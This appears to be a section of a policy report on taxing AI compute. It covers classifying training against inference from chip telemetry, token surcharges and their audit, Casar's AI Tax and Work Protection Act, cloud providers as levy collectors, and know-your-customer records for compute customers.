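If training and inference are taxed at different rates, a tax office needs a way to check what a company says its chips were doing. Workload classification is the attempt to infer this from power use and similar signals, without looking at the customer's code or data. The signals differ because inference, unlike training, has no backward pass and so loads a chip differently.

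In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested the idea in June 2026 on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to recent data-centre chips. Once a second, they recorded readings that the chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They used these readings to train a classifier to distinguish training from other jobs. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell on the hardest of the jobs the researchers had disguised.

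The classifier is accurate enough if the taxpayer is honest. If it mislabelled 1.8 per cent of a million GPU-hours, a levy of 2 cents per GPU-hour on training and nothing on inference would be wrong by at most $360.

Errors could still cause trouble if most jobs were not training. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier mislabels 1.8 per cent of training jobs and 1.8 per cent of the others. It would correctly flag about 98 training jobs and wrongly flag about 16 others. About one flagged job in seven would give the customer good grounds to appeal, and each appeal might require the customer to reveal what it was doing. Training made up a much larger share of Rahman and Tajdari's test, at about six runs in ten.

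Even a perfect classifier would not resolve the cases of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A chip does the same work whether it generates text for a customer or to train a later model, so the classifier could detect the text generation but not its purpose. A tax office would still need the developer's records and a legal definition.

For tax purposes, the apparatus is worth building only if the law taxes training and inference differently. Safety regulators may want it anyway to find undeclared training runs, and a tax office could then use their results. But building it just to collect a levy of a cent or two would be a poor use of money.

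### Taxing the answer instead of the chip

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on the tokens that a model provider bills, rather than a charge on chips or operations. The provider would pay the surcharge to the government. It would apply only to inference, and only to companies above a certain revenue, to protect small ones.

The tax would also apply only to final consumption. A person who pays for a chatbot to plan a holiday would bear the tax, but a bank that pays for the same model to answer its customers' letters would not, because the bank is using it to produce something else. Value-added taxes follow a similar principle, and sellers know how to apply it. A business buyer gives its tax number, and the seller treats the sale accordingly. Mixed use would be harder to tax, as when a freelance translator uses one subscription for both work and recipes, but tax offices already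 deal with such cases.

However, the limit fits poorly with the authors' aim of replacing the tax revenue that governments lose when AI takes over people's jobs, because most of those jobs are in businesses. A company that replaced its call centre with a model would be an intermediate consumer and would pay no token tax. A value-added tax would eventually apply to the call centre's work through the price of whatever the company sells, but a token tax would not. For an oversight levy, the exemption would shrink the base considerably without improving safety.

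Their main argument for charging by token rather than by FLOP is the example of the website code. If better software halves the operations needed to generate the code, a FLOP charge also halves, but a token charge stays the same, as does the code's value.

The argument holds for a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage. At $10 per million tokens, a 10 per cent surcharge is $1. If the improvement halves the provider's costs and competition then halves the price, the tax falls to 50 cents, the same drop as under the FLOP charge. The tax stays at $1 only if the provider keeps the savings.

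A fixed charge per token can also fail to track the value of an answer, because the number of tokens in an answer can change. A new version of the model might need half as many operations per token but write four times as many tokens because it reasons at length before it answers. A FLOP charge would then double and a fixed token charge would quadruple, even if the answer were no better than before.

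### Auditing a token count

A provider knows how many tokens its model processed, and outsiders mostly do not. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose three stages of audit.

As a first check, the company whose chips run the model would keep its own log of token use, and the tax office would compare that log with the provider's declaration. This works only if the provider and the company running the chips are separate. Google, for example, develops models and runs them in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on a combined company, but its log would not be independent.

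If the outside check fails, the tax office would use a standard rate, modelled on Norway's norm taxes. An independent commission would publish the average number of tokens that each type of model uses per request. Suppose the average is 2,000 and a provider declares 5 billion tokens for 10 million requests, or 500 per request. The provider would instead be taxed on 20 billion tokens, based on the commission's average. The auditor would then need to know only which model ran and how often, though a provider could also misstate the model.

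The last resort is an audit from inside, in which the provider must show a third party how the model generated its answers. Companies would resist this because it exposes trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues hope to need it rarely, but they acknowledge that outside checks and standard rates are both unsolved problems, so for now only the audit from inside would work. This makes it hard to accept the "high" rating for auditability that they give a token tax in their comparison. They also concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, and they would welcome combining the two.

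Hidden reasoning is the hardest part to count. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user sees little or none of it. If each answer has 500 visible tokens and 9,500 hidden ones, a charge of 50 cents per million tokens on a billion answers would come to $250,000 if the tax office counted only the visible tokens, and $5 million if it counted them all. Researchers have proposed estimating the hidden tokens from the question and the answer, but a model can use very different numbers of them on the same question.

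The count of visible tokens depends on the tokenizer. If one company's tokenizer cuts a report into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 700, the second company would owe 30 per cent less under a fixed charge per token. Irwin and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the tax would encourage companies to make their tokenizers more efficient. That is a fair point about energy, but the tax base would shrink whenever companies fitted more text into each token.

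They set separate rates for different languages because they take the differences between languages more seriously. A percentage surcharge alone would not remove these differences. If a text takes twice as many tokens in Burmese as in English, to use an invented ratio, providers that bill by the token already charge twice as much for the Burmese text before tax. Separate rates would require an international body to agree on a table of languages as well as a table of models, and on a rule for conversations that mix two languages.

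These difficulties all concern text. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that an American bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition is broad enough to include the pieces into which a model divides an image or a sound recording, but it does not specify how large a piece should be.

### Fifty cents per million tokens

By June 2026 some American progressives were proposing taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). The idea has supporters in business too. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models, and that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10 per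 cent tax on its tokens.

According to BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*, the investor Mark Cuban proposes a fixed federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. He thinks it could raise $10 billion a year to reduce the national debt and would push large operators to use energy more efficiently. According to the same article on cryptonewz, opponents expect the tax to harm American competitiveness and expand government tracking. At 50 cents, raising $10 billion would take 20,000 trillion taxed tokens a year, and a lower rate would require more.

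Fifty cents sounds small, but how heavy it is depends on the price of the tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Tax at 50 cents per million | Share of the price | Tax at 2% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 cents | 5% | 20 cents |
| $1 | 50 cents | 50% | 2 cents |
| 10 cents | 50 cents | 500% | 0.2 cents |

A fixed charge therefore falls most heavily on small, cheap models, which are the least likely to need international oversight. It would also become a larger share of the price as prices fell, unless the government kept cutting the rate. Providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, so a customer who wanted a short summary of a long document would pay more tax relative to the price than one who wanted a long story from a short prompt.

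The rate of 50 cents per million tokens is also much higher than the levy of 1 cent per GPU-hour on the hypothetical invoice. A chip that processes 5,000 tokens a second, an assumed speed for a fairly small model, processes 18 million in an hour. The tax on them would be $9, or four and a half times the chip's rent for that hour. To match the levy, the rate would have to be about one-eighteenth of a cent per million tokens.

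### Casar's bill

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argued that a tax should measure both the tokens and the computing power that companies use to train and run their models, so that companies could not game the token count (Casar, 2026). The bill he later introduced on 6 August, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), replaces computing power with revenue.

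According to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would charge a company 2 per cent of the fair market value of the tokens it processed or 3 per cent of what it received for AI services, whichever is larger. The amount received would include certain dealings with related companies.

Both rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, went above 5 per cent. The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the announcement of the bill, calls the payers "big AI companies" but gives no size threshold.

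Casar told the New York Times, in an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, that taxing the higher of the two would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The revenue formula would usually give the higher figure. A company that sold $100 million of tokens at market price would owe $3 million by the revenue formula and $2 million by the token formula. The token formula gives the higher figure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A company with many free users, for example, could earn $100 million but process tokens worth $300 million, and it would then owe $6 million.

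Taxing tokens at their market value addresses the problem of free use, but someone has to decide what a free answer would have sold for. A law that taxes tokens "processed" must also specify whether that includes the tokens a model reads during training. At a market value of $1 per million tokens and a tax rate of 2%, including a training run on 20 trillion tokens would add $20 million to the base and $400,000 to the tax.

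For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the bill would instead tax the company that deploys the model, but only if the company used it to cut workforce costs. A tax office can measure hours or revenue, but it would struggle to establish why a company had installed the model. There might also be no sale to record, because the company could be running the model on its own chips.

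The revenue would pay for public jobs in the United States, not for oversight. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution doubt that any tax specific to AI would do as much as its supporters hope, partly because it might raise too little to address the national debt. An oversight body needs far less money. Casar's article points to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone service in the United States. Officials adjust the fund's charge on telephone companies every quarter so that it raises what the fund needs. An international levy might use the same rule, which would bring in a steady sum even if the number of GPU-hours or tokens doubled in a year.

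The House referred Casar's bill to its committees on taxation and on education and the workforce. Representative Ro Khanna of California joined the three original sponsors on 20 August. The House has not voted on the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

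## Cloud providers as collection agents

A flat levy on GPU-hours requires a count of the hours each customer rented, and the companies that rent out chips already keep one for billing. A government could therefore require them to collect the levy, as airlines collect the ticket levy.

Tax law often makes an intermediary collect a tax because the intermediary is easier to reach than the people who owe it. A country has far fewer shops than shoppers, and a shop already records each sale and receives the buyer's money. Employers that withhold income tax from wages are in a similar position. A cloud provider may have thousands of customers, some of them abroad, and it can cut off service to any that do not pay.

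### From the meter to the treasury

For the company on the imagined invoice, which rents 1,000 chips for a 30-day month, collection would work like this:

1. Meter: the provider's software records when it allocates each chip to the customer and when the customer releases it, which gives 720,000 GPU-hours.
2. Invoice: the provider adds a line for the levy, $7,200 at 1 cent per GPU-hour.
3. Collect: the customer pays the levy with the rent. If it refuses, the provider can suspend its access.
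4. File a return: every quarter, the provider declares the hours it rented out, any exempt hours and the levy due.
5. Remit: the provider pays that sum to the tax office.
6. Keep records: the provider stores its allocation logs, invoices and exemption papers for several years in case of an audit.

Bills sometimes change after the provider has sent them. If the provider refunds 20,000 GPU-hours because of a power failure, the levy due on its next return should fall by $200. If a customer goes bankrupt before paying, the provider could reclaim the levy, as sellers can in many value-added tax systems.

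An auditor can check a return against the provider's stock of chips. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares 56 million rented, 8 million used by its own staff, 6 million unsold and 2 million lost to repairs. To hide 5 million rented hours and save $50,000, the provider would have to report them in another category, most easily as unsold. Its power and network records could show whether the chips were idle during those hours.

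*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a similar audit for a possible American limit on how much computing foreign clouds may sell to certain customers. Providers would add up each customer's use from their allocation logs, compare the total with the hours they billed, and report twice a year. This would catch honest mistakes, but not a provider that falsified both its logs and its bills. The count of installed chips is therefore a valuable extra check, especially if the tax office can confirm it from the chip makers' sales records.

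### What the meter records contain

The idea of using cloud providers this way comes from safety regulation. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that providers could keep records for governments, verify what AI companies report and enforce rules by cutting off access, and they also wanted providers to protect AI models from theft. They compared providers to banks, which have to identify their customers and watch for illicit payments, and noted that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank.

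Their study sets out what providers log. It draws on privacy policies and on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Record | Do providers keep it? | Could a customer falsify it? | Use in a levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details | Yes | Often | Identifying the payer |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all | Counting GPU-hours |
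| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at some cost in speed | Checking the count |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, probably at some cost in speed | Estimating operations |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Not applicable | None, for a flat levy |

The hours are therefore the most reliable part of the record, and the customer's identity is among the least reliable. Providers deliberately avoid looking at code and data, which customers expect them to keep confidential.

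Heim and colleagues acknowledge that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices computing. They infer that the internal systems must be accurate because the providers' business depends on them. That is probably right, but a tax office would still want to test the metering software, as inspectors test petrol pumps.

Later work mostly supports them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes billing by the GPU-hour, minute or second as a common model, with separate charges for storage and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as usable now but warns that each provider sees only its own customers and nobody adds up the totals. Avellar and Grunewald are more cautious. They rate their audit as only moderately effective because a sophisticated company could evade it, and they want providers to share information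 so that customers cannot stay under a limit by splitting work among several clouds.

Splitting usage among providers is a serious problem for a limit or a tax-free allowance, but it does not matter under a levy that starts with the first hour. A customer that rents 360,000 GPU-hours from each of two providers owes the same $7,200 as one that rents all 720,000 from a single provider.

### Chips, platforms and finished models

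Some cloud customers rent chips by the hour. Many instead use a managed platform, where they submit a job, such as fine-tuning a model, and the provider decides which chips will run it. Others pay only for access to a finished model.

| Service | What the customer typically pays for | Who holds the record of chip time | Who should owe the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | GPU-hours | The provider | The customer |
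| Managed platform | Jobs or machine time | The provider | The customer, or the provider if jobs share chips |
| Finished model | Tokens | Whoever runs the chips | The company that runs the model |

With rented chips, the customer knows how many it asked for and can check the bill. On a managed platform, the customer may see only a price per job, so the provider's log of which chips ran the job becomes the main evidence of the computing power used.

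A customer's bill for using a finished model is a poor measure of chip time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four keep a token count for each request. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to other companies' models, passes on the model maker's count and adds its own billing data. But one chip may serve many customers at once, and neither record shows how much of its time each one used. Ansari also warns that such records are dependable only if the company running the model cooperates.

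Even very large technology companies buy AI through cloud providers. Meta spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI models through Microsoft's Azure, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Meta is one of Microsoft's largest AI customers* (Constantin, 2026). Whoever runs the models could report the GPU-hours used to answer Meta's requests, which Meta itself could hardly do.

The levy should therefore stop at the company that runs the model. That company would owe 1 cent for each GPU-hour and recover the cost through its token prices, and the amount would be too small to list separately. A cloud provider that runs the model on its own chips has no rental to record and must declare the hours as its own use.

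### When one cloud rents from another

Suppose a large cloud provider rents 1,000 GPUs to a smaller one for 30 days, which comes to 720,000 GPU-hours. The smaller provider rents 600,000 of those hours to an AI company and fails to sell the other 120,000.

If the law charges every rental, the large cloud collects $7,200 from the smaller one, which collects another $6,000 from the AI company. The treasury receives $13,200 for chips that should have yielded $7,200. The levy could just as easily go unpaid if the large cloud assumes that the smaller one will collect it from the final user, while the smaller one assumes that it was already included in the price it paid.

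Sales taxes deal with this through resale certificates. The smaller cloud would certify that it is buying the hours to resell them, and the large cloud would charge it no levy. The smaller cloud would then collect $6,000 from the AI company and owe $1,200 itself for the hours it could not sell.

Value-added taxes use credits instead. The large cloud would collect the full $7,200 levy. The smaller cloud would charge the AI company $6,000 of levy and keep it as a credit for what it had already paid on the same hours. The credit must cover only the hours it resold, or the unsold hours would be free of the levy.

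| Rule | Large cloud remits | Smaller cloud remits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge every rental | $7,200 | $6,000 | $13,200 |
| Each leaves it to the other | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Resale certificate | $0 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Credit for hours resold | $7,200 | $0 | $7,200 |

Credits are safer for the treasury because, with a certificate, all the money depends on the smaller cloud, which might fail before it files its return. This is a real possibility among "neoclouds", the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026) reports that shares in several of them lost almost half their value in the month to early November 2026, as Microsoft cut the number of neoclouds it rents from.

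Real chains are also less tidy than the example. Microsoft is a reseller in some deals, but it is the final user of about 100,000 Nvidia chips that it agreed to rent from the neocloud Nebius, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave*. The chips are for its own teams, so that it can rent out its own data centres to customers. A certificate that covered everything Microsoft rents would exempt the hours its own staff use, so each certificate should cover particular hours and not the whole company.

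Some chains involve three companies. CryptoRank relays a Reuters report that Google used the neocloud CoreWeave to support its work for OpenAI. AI developers can also rent out capacity. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how xAI began renting capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. In December 2026 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described start-ups that appeared to have rented too much. Such a company would have paid the levy as a final customer before becoming a reseller partway through its contract.

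A third method avoids most of this paperwork. The law could charge only the first rental, by whoever operates the chips. The smaller cloud would pay $7,200 and include it in its prices, like its electricity bill. This works well for a levy on hours because resale adds no hours, but a percentage charge on the first rental would miss the reseller's markup.

The weakness of charging the first rental is that the operator may not know the final customer. If the law exempted universities, for example, a university that rented from the smaller cloud would have to claim a refund. If there are few or no exemptions, charging only the first rental seems the best choice.

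### Chicago's tax on leased computing

Ramzanali's list of ways to tax AI includes a tax on cloud computing, and Chicago already has one. The city's personal property lease transaction tax covers many kinds of rented goods, as well as "nonpossessory computer leases", in which a customer uses a provider's computer without taking possession of it. EY (2026) lists cloud software and cloud infrastructure among the services subject to the tax.

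Chicago's tax is charged on the rental price. It applies to leases made in the city and to the use there of property leased elsewhere, according to National Law Review. The rate rose from 11 to 15 per cent on 1 January 2026. On the imagined invoice, a customer that used all the computing in Chicago would owe $216,000, thirty times the international levy.

The city once charged a general rate of 9 per cent and a lower rate of 5.25 per cent for customers who used a provider's computer to process data they had supplied themselves. Somebody therefore had to determine where the data came from. That is no longer necessary because the rate is now 15 per cent for all leases, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Illinois* (2025).

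Disputes about scope began in 2015, when the city issued Ruling 12, which explained how the tax applied to online services. The Chicago Department of Finance received so many requests for guidance that it issued a further bulletin. The city council also exempted certain small new businesses.

A harder question was whether a provider with no office or staff in Chicago had to collect the tax. American law requires some connection between a seller and the place that taxes it, and Ruling 12 largely left this question open, according to Mondaq. The US Supreme Court has since allowed states to make distant sellers collect sales tax, which probably helps the city. Chicago also has to know where customers use the computing, which is difficult when a customer has staff in ten cities. An international levy could instead depend on where the chips are, since a data centre is easier to locate than its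 users.

Chicago shows that a government can tax cloud bills and make providers collect the tax. It is weaker evidence that providers could count GPU-hours for a levy, because a tax set as a percentage of the bill requires only the price.

### When the provider has a stake in the customer

A provider and its customer check each other's figures, but this protects the rent better than the levy, because the two could agree to understate the hours without changing the rent. They could invoice $1.44 million as 500,000 GPU-hours at $2.88 instead of 720,000 at $2, which would cut the levy from $7,200 to $5,000. An auditor therefore needs the allocation logs as well as the invoice.

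A cloud provider and an unrelated customer have little reason to risk fraud for $2,200, but the temptation is greater when the sums are large and the companies are closely tied. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and the AI developer are one company or close partners. Google is both provider and developer. Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring, according to CryptoRank.

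*Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $121.3 billion on capacity from Google, $120.5 billion from SpaceX, which owns xAI, and $110 billion from Amazon. If the whole SpaceX contract paid for chips at the hypothetical $2 an hour, it would buy about 60 billion GPU-hours. The levy would be roughly $600 million over the life of the contract, and hiding a tenth of the hours would save $60 million. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so it is not an obvious accomplice, but it has a strong reason to keep such a large customer happy.

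Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, a register of advanced chips and perhaps licences for providers. These would also help with a levy, though licensing every provider seems excessive for a charge of 0.5 per cent.

Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published for Senator Ron Wyden, deals with the problem more directly. It would tax data-centre operators on their gross receipts at a low single-digit rate. For operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, the tax office would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's running expenses and a profit margin, and would tax that total if it was higher than actual receipts. The same rule would apply to a data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. The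 proposal gives both dollar thresholds only as examples.

If a data centre's costs and margin come to $990 million a year but it charges a partner $700 million, a 2 per cent tax would be $19.8 million, based on costs and margin, instead of $14 million, based on the price charged. A levy on GPU-hours could use a simpler version, in which the tax office presumes that every working chip is in use unless the provider proves otherwise. The provider with 100,000 chips would then owe the levy on 70 million hours a month, including those its own staff used, minus any it could show were idle.

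### Mistakes, costs and small providers

The law must also specify who pays when a provider gets the levy wrong. If a provider undercounts 56 million GPU-hours by 1 per cent, the shortfall is $5,600. The provider should make up the shortfall because it runs the meter. A penalty makes sense only for carelessness or fraud.

False resale certificates are harder to deal with, because the false information comes from the customer. American export law offers a possible standard. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, a chip maker is not responsible for what a reseller does with its chips unless it knew of a plan to divert them. But it must ask questions if it sees warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. Likewise, a cloud provider could rely on a certificate in good faith, but not if a well-known AI developer with no cloud customers claimed to be reselling 10,000 chips.

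Resellers with thin margins have reason to worry about any tax on turnover. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that Wyden's tax applies whether or not a company can afford to pay, and could take more than its entire profit. Suppose a reseller rents a chip for $2 an hour, charges $2.10 and spends 9 cents on staff and support, leaving a profit of 1 cent. A 2 per cent tax on its receipts would come to 4.2 cents. A levy of 1 cent an hour would also wipe out the profit unless the reseller could add it to the price. Customers are more likely to accept the increase if every competing provider charges the levy too.

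Collecting the levy should add only modest administrative work for a provider that already bills by the hour, but much of the cost is fixed. If software, returns and audits cost $50,000 a year, a provider would have to rent out about 570 chips around the clock to collect that much in levy. Some American states let shops keep a small share of the sales tax they collect, and cloud providers could likewise keep a share of the levy. Exempting very small providers is more sensible than compensating them this way.

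Existing thresholds for data centres are too high for this purpose. Alberta's planned 2 per cent levy on computer hardware, due to start on 31 December 2026, covers only data centres with a load of at least 75 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *Data center crackdown*. At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, that is about 37,500 chips. A cloud provider just below the threshold could avoid almost $3.3 million a year at 1 cent per GPU-hour. A data centre's size is also a poor guide to how large its operator's business is. The Logic reports that some operators in Alberta offer only colocation, so their clients own the hardware.

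With a threshold of 1,000 chips for a whole corporate group, a levy would lose at most $87,600 a year from each exempt provider. Large clouds might then try to rent from many small ones. Wyden's proposal addresses this by exempting small local operators only if they do not sell to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. A levy could charge large clouds for any hours they rent from exempt suppliers. Small resellers that own no chips need no special rule, because the cloud they rent from will already have charged them.

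## Know-your-customer records

A cloud provider's meter record shows how much computing power an account used, but not who was behind the account. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that the provider needs a know-your-customer (KYC) record for that, meaning a verified record of who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Banks keep KYC records because laws against money laundering require them. A cloud provider needs to know little more than that the payment will go through if its only concern is getting paid.

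Suppose the company on the imagined invoice is a shell set up by a large AI developer. The meter record of 720,000 GPU-hours and the flat levy of $7,200 would still be correct, but only a KYC record could connect those hours to the developer.

### When a levy needs to know the customer

A flat charge on every GPU-hour can be collected without identifying customers, because the treasury loses no revenue when a customer uses a false name but pays its bill. Identity starts to matter when the law treats some customers differently from others.

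| Design of the levy | What someone must establish about the customer | Can one provider do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat charge on every hour | Nothing | Not needed |
| Exemption for universities | That it is a university and uses the hours itself | Mostly |
| Rate that varies by the customer's country | Where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Only if it discloses its owners |
| Tax-free allowance for each corporate group | The group's hours at every provider | No |
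| Lower rate for some uses | What its chips are doing | Not without looking at its work |

Lawmakers could avoid some of this work by basing each country's rate on the data centre's location. An allowance for small users is more tempting, because it would spare them a charge that raises very little. Without it, a start-up that rents ten chips for a month would owe $72.

### A scheme borrowed from banking

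Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud providers identify their largest AI customers. They wanted officials to know who was training the most capable models. They also wanted to close a gap in American export controls, which stopped some Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

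The scheme uses a threshold measured in operations, with a suggested level of about the number used to train GPT-4. The provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and converts it into operations. Warnings go off when the total reaches 50 and then 80 per cent of the threshold. If the provider has not verified the customer by the time the total reaches the threshold, it must cut off the customer's access. A levy on GPU-hours could use the same running totals without converting them.

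For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting to. The provider would also identify the company's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who has substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. If a company has five equal owners, each holds only 20 per cent, so the provider would have to work out who has substantial control.

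Companies already give most of this information to their banks, so they could easily supply it again. Verifying it is harder. Egan and Heim hoped that an American register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

The history of banking rules also suggests how customers and providers might react. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting larger sums across several accounts or days. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

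Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below their threshold or far above it. Developers also prefer to train a large model on one cluster of closely connected chips, which would be hard to assemble from several providers. That makes structuring, or splitting use to stay under the threshold, less likely for training runs. But the scheme leaves out inference, and a company can easily serve half its users from one provider's chips and half from another's. A levy on all GPU-hours would therefore give customers more scope for structuring.

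Checking customers could also cost more under a levy than under Egan and Heim's scheme. They cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime, but they think their own scheme would be cheap because it would cover only a few very large customers. A levy with an allowance could require checks on many more. If a provider spent $200 on verifying each of 10,000 customers, the total of $2 million would equal a year's levy on about 23,000 chips.

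### American rules for foreign customers

The US government has been trying to introduce know-your-customer rules for cloud computing since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose some. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

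Providers would also have had to require their foreign resellers to carry out the same checks, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The Secretary of Commerce could have banned business with particular customers or countries, or set conditions on it.

Another part of the draft, based on President Biden's executive order on AI, would have required providers to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology). The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

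Industry had raised doubts about identity checks before the department wrote the draft. Lu cites 2021 comments by ITIF and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, when discussing how a customer could defeat the checks. The customer could lie, use stolen documents, hide behind a shell company or buy access to an account that the provider had already verified. The draft's AI provisions created another difficulty because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out, providers themselves would have to determine whether a customer might be training a dangerous model.

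Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules before the end of 2024. None appears to have followed, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still describes the lack of a KYC regime as a gap, citing Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

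In November 2026 the department used export controls instead. American controls had not previously barred data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must therefore investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

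Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as 15,824 units, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

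A levy could reuse these ownership checks for only some of the customers it covers. The rule requires a check on whether a customer's parent is in a listed country, and an American or French group could pass without anyone recording which other companies belong to it. The threshold also applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese group that rented 700 H100s in each of three unconnected data centres would apparently stay below it, if those data centres had no similar customers.

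Another American proposal, *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), includes KYC requirements in a broader plan for regulating cloud companies. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would require less. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports could help an export investigator but would be little use to a tax office, which needs a figure from every provider. The EU's AI Act puts the duty to report training compute on model developers, so it does not give a tax office verified records of who rents chips.

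### One group and three providers

Suppose a levy gives each corporate group a tax-free allowance of 500,000 GPU-hours a month and charges 1 cent for each GPU-hour above it. A group has three wholly owned subsidiaries with different names, and each rents from a different provider. Each provider uses Egan and Heim's warnings at 50 and 80 per cent.

| Customer | GPU-hours in the month | Share of allowance | Warning at its provider | Levy if assessed alone |
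|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary A | 390,000 | 78% | At 50% | $0 |
| Subsidiary B | 350,000 | 70% | At 50% | $0 |
| Subsidiary C | 240,000 | 48% | None | $0 |
| Whole group | 980,000 | 196% | None for the total | $4,800 |

The group should owe $4,800, but each provider charges nothing because its own customer is within the allowance. This happens even though all three meters are accurate. Better KYC checks by each provider would not be enough on their own either, because the first provider could learn exactly who owned subsidiary A and still not know that subsidiary B existed.

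Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch customers who split their use. They acknowledge that American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, although regulators have allowed companies to share information about cyber threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. In this example, the three customer lists would share no names, so the method would find a match only if each provider had already traced its customer to the same parent. The providers would still need to add up the hours.

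The tax office could do this more simply with a central register. Each provider would file its customers' tax numbers and monthly GPU-hours. The tax office would link each tax number to an ultimate parent, add up the group's hours and subtract the allowance once. It would then bill the parent $4,800, without telling any provider what the group had rented elsewhere.

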